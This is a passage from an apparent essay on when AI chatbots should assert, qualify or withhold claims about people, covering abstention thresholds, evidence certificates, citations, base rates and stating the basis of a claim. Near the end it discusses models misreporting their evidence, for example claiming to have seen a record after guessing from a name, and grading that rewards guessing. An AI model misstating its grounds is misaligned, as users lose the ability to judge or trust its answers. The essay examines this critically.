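All of these remedies withhold some true claims. Suppose a model would give 200 answers that each have a 0.7 probability of being correct. A threshold of 0.9 would keep about 60 errors from users, along with about 140 correct answers. Under the proposed scoring, abstaining is better, since answering would earn 140 points and lose 540. Abstaining may be worse for someone who can easily check an answer, such as a crossword solver. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but they think this varies too much between users and applications to be practical. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

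Certificates are likely to remove more answers and cost more to produce, because somebody has to obtain and verify records for each claim. Jülich accepts this and discusses several harms that answering "Undetermined" could cause. A benefits office may have to decide a claim by a legal deadline whether or not the chatbot has settled it. If a chatbot keeps answering "Undetermined" about a named person, readers may begin to suspect that person. Groups about whom institutions keep poor records may receive the answer more often and suffer more delays. According to Jülich, Wu also mentions such unequal effects.

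A base rate could be useful when a person's record is thin, since it is often the only evidence available. If a developer forbids the use of base rates, the people with the thinnest records get the least help, but flat claims about them based on base rates are open to the objections that Moss and others raise. Wu's preference for qualified claims seems to suit this problem better than a choice between a flat claim and silence, provided that the qualification makes clear what evidence is missing.

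Citations carry a separate risk that the source doesn't support the claim. In the corruption case, a chatbot might cite a genuine committee report about a different lease by the same secretary, or cite the right report for something the committee never found. Jülich therefore requires checking whether the source supports the claim, without relying on the model that extracted it. This adds work, but without the check, a citation could make a lottery assertion more misleading by suggesting evidence that doesn't exist.

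Readers may not catch the problem themselves. In a 2026 experiment by Knor and colleagues on political searches, features such as cited sources did not make people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer. Search tools don't remove the reward for guessing. Kalai and colleagues observe that ordinary grading still rewards the model for guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

A certificate that passes every check shows only that the claim meets the declared standard. If the company's friends controlled the congressional committee, the committee's report could satisfy the rules and still be wrong. A requirement to give reasons doesn't guarantee good ones either. American credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons for turning an applicant down, either at once or on request. "Many people in your district default" would be specific enough to dispute, but it would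 still be a statistic about other people.

### Stating the basis

A model can also give its evidence instead of a conclusion. If a user asks where a stranger called Lindgren was born, the model could reply "I have no information about her, but people with this name are usually from Sweden". The second half is a claim about a group, about which the model may have plenty of evidence. If the generalisation is true and well supported, every norm of assertion considered here can permit it, and the model has not said outright where Lindgren was born.

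Citing the ground also corrects the mistake that remained after adding "probably". If a chatbot tells the dentist's acquaintance that people called Kowalczyk are usually from Poland, she can see that she has already taken the surname into account, so she stays 90% confident. She also knows that a birth record would give her more evidence.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives similar advice for scientific claims. It distinguishes the hypothesis, the evidence and the claim that a system finally makes, and recommends that the system cut the claim back to the strongest version the evidence licenses and report what the evidence leaves unsettled. For the dentist, the possible versions include "He was born in Poland", "He was probably born in Poland" and "People with this surname are usually from Poland". The strongest licensed version depends on the norm. A high-probability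 norm may permit the flat claim, the knowledge norm would permit nothing stronger than "probably", and someone who extends Moss's rule to birthplaces might permit only the generalisation. The advice to match the claim to the evidence therefore does not settle the dispute between the norms, but stating the basis is acceptable whichever norm is right.

The generalisation can still be wrong. A model learns about the people mentioned in texts, who may differ from the people users ask about. If writers have mostly described Kowalczyks who became known in Poland, the training text will overstate the share of Kowalczyks born there. The model may also misreport its basis. If it recalled a biography of Astrid Lindgren but cited only her name as its basis, a well-supported answer would sound weak. If it guessed from the name but claimed to have seen a record, it would misstate its evidence even if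 the answer were true. The experiments on models' written reasoning show that a model can misdescribe how it reached an answer, so developers would have to check these statements as well.

Stating the basis for a claim about a person can also be tactless. If a visitor asks what Maria does at the hospital, "Most women on such lists are nurses" leaves room for her to be a surgeon, but Maria might reasonably object to it. "I don't know, but the front desk can tell you" would serve the visitor better. Claims about things usually don't have this problem. A chatbot that has no tracking data could tell the courier's customer "About one parcel in 1,000 goes missing, and I can't see where yours is". She can still plan on the parcel arriving, and she knows to keep checking.
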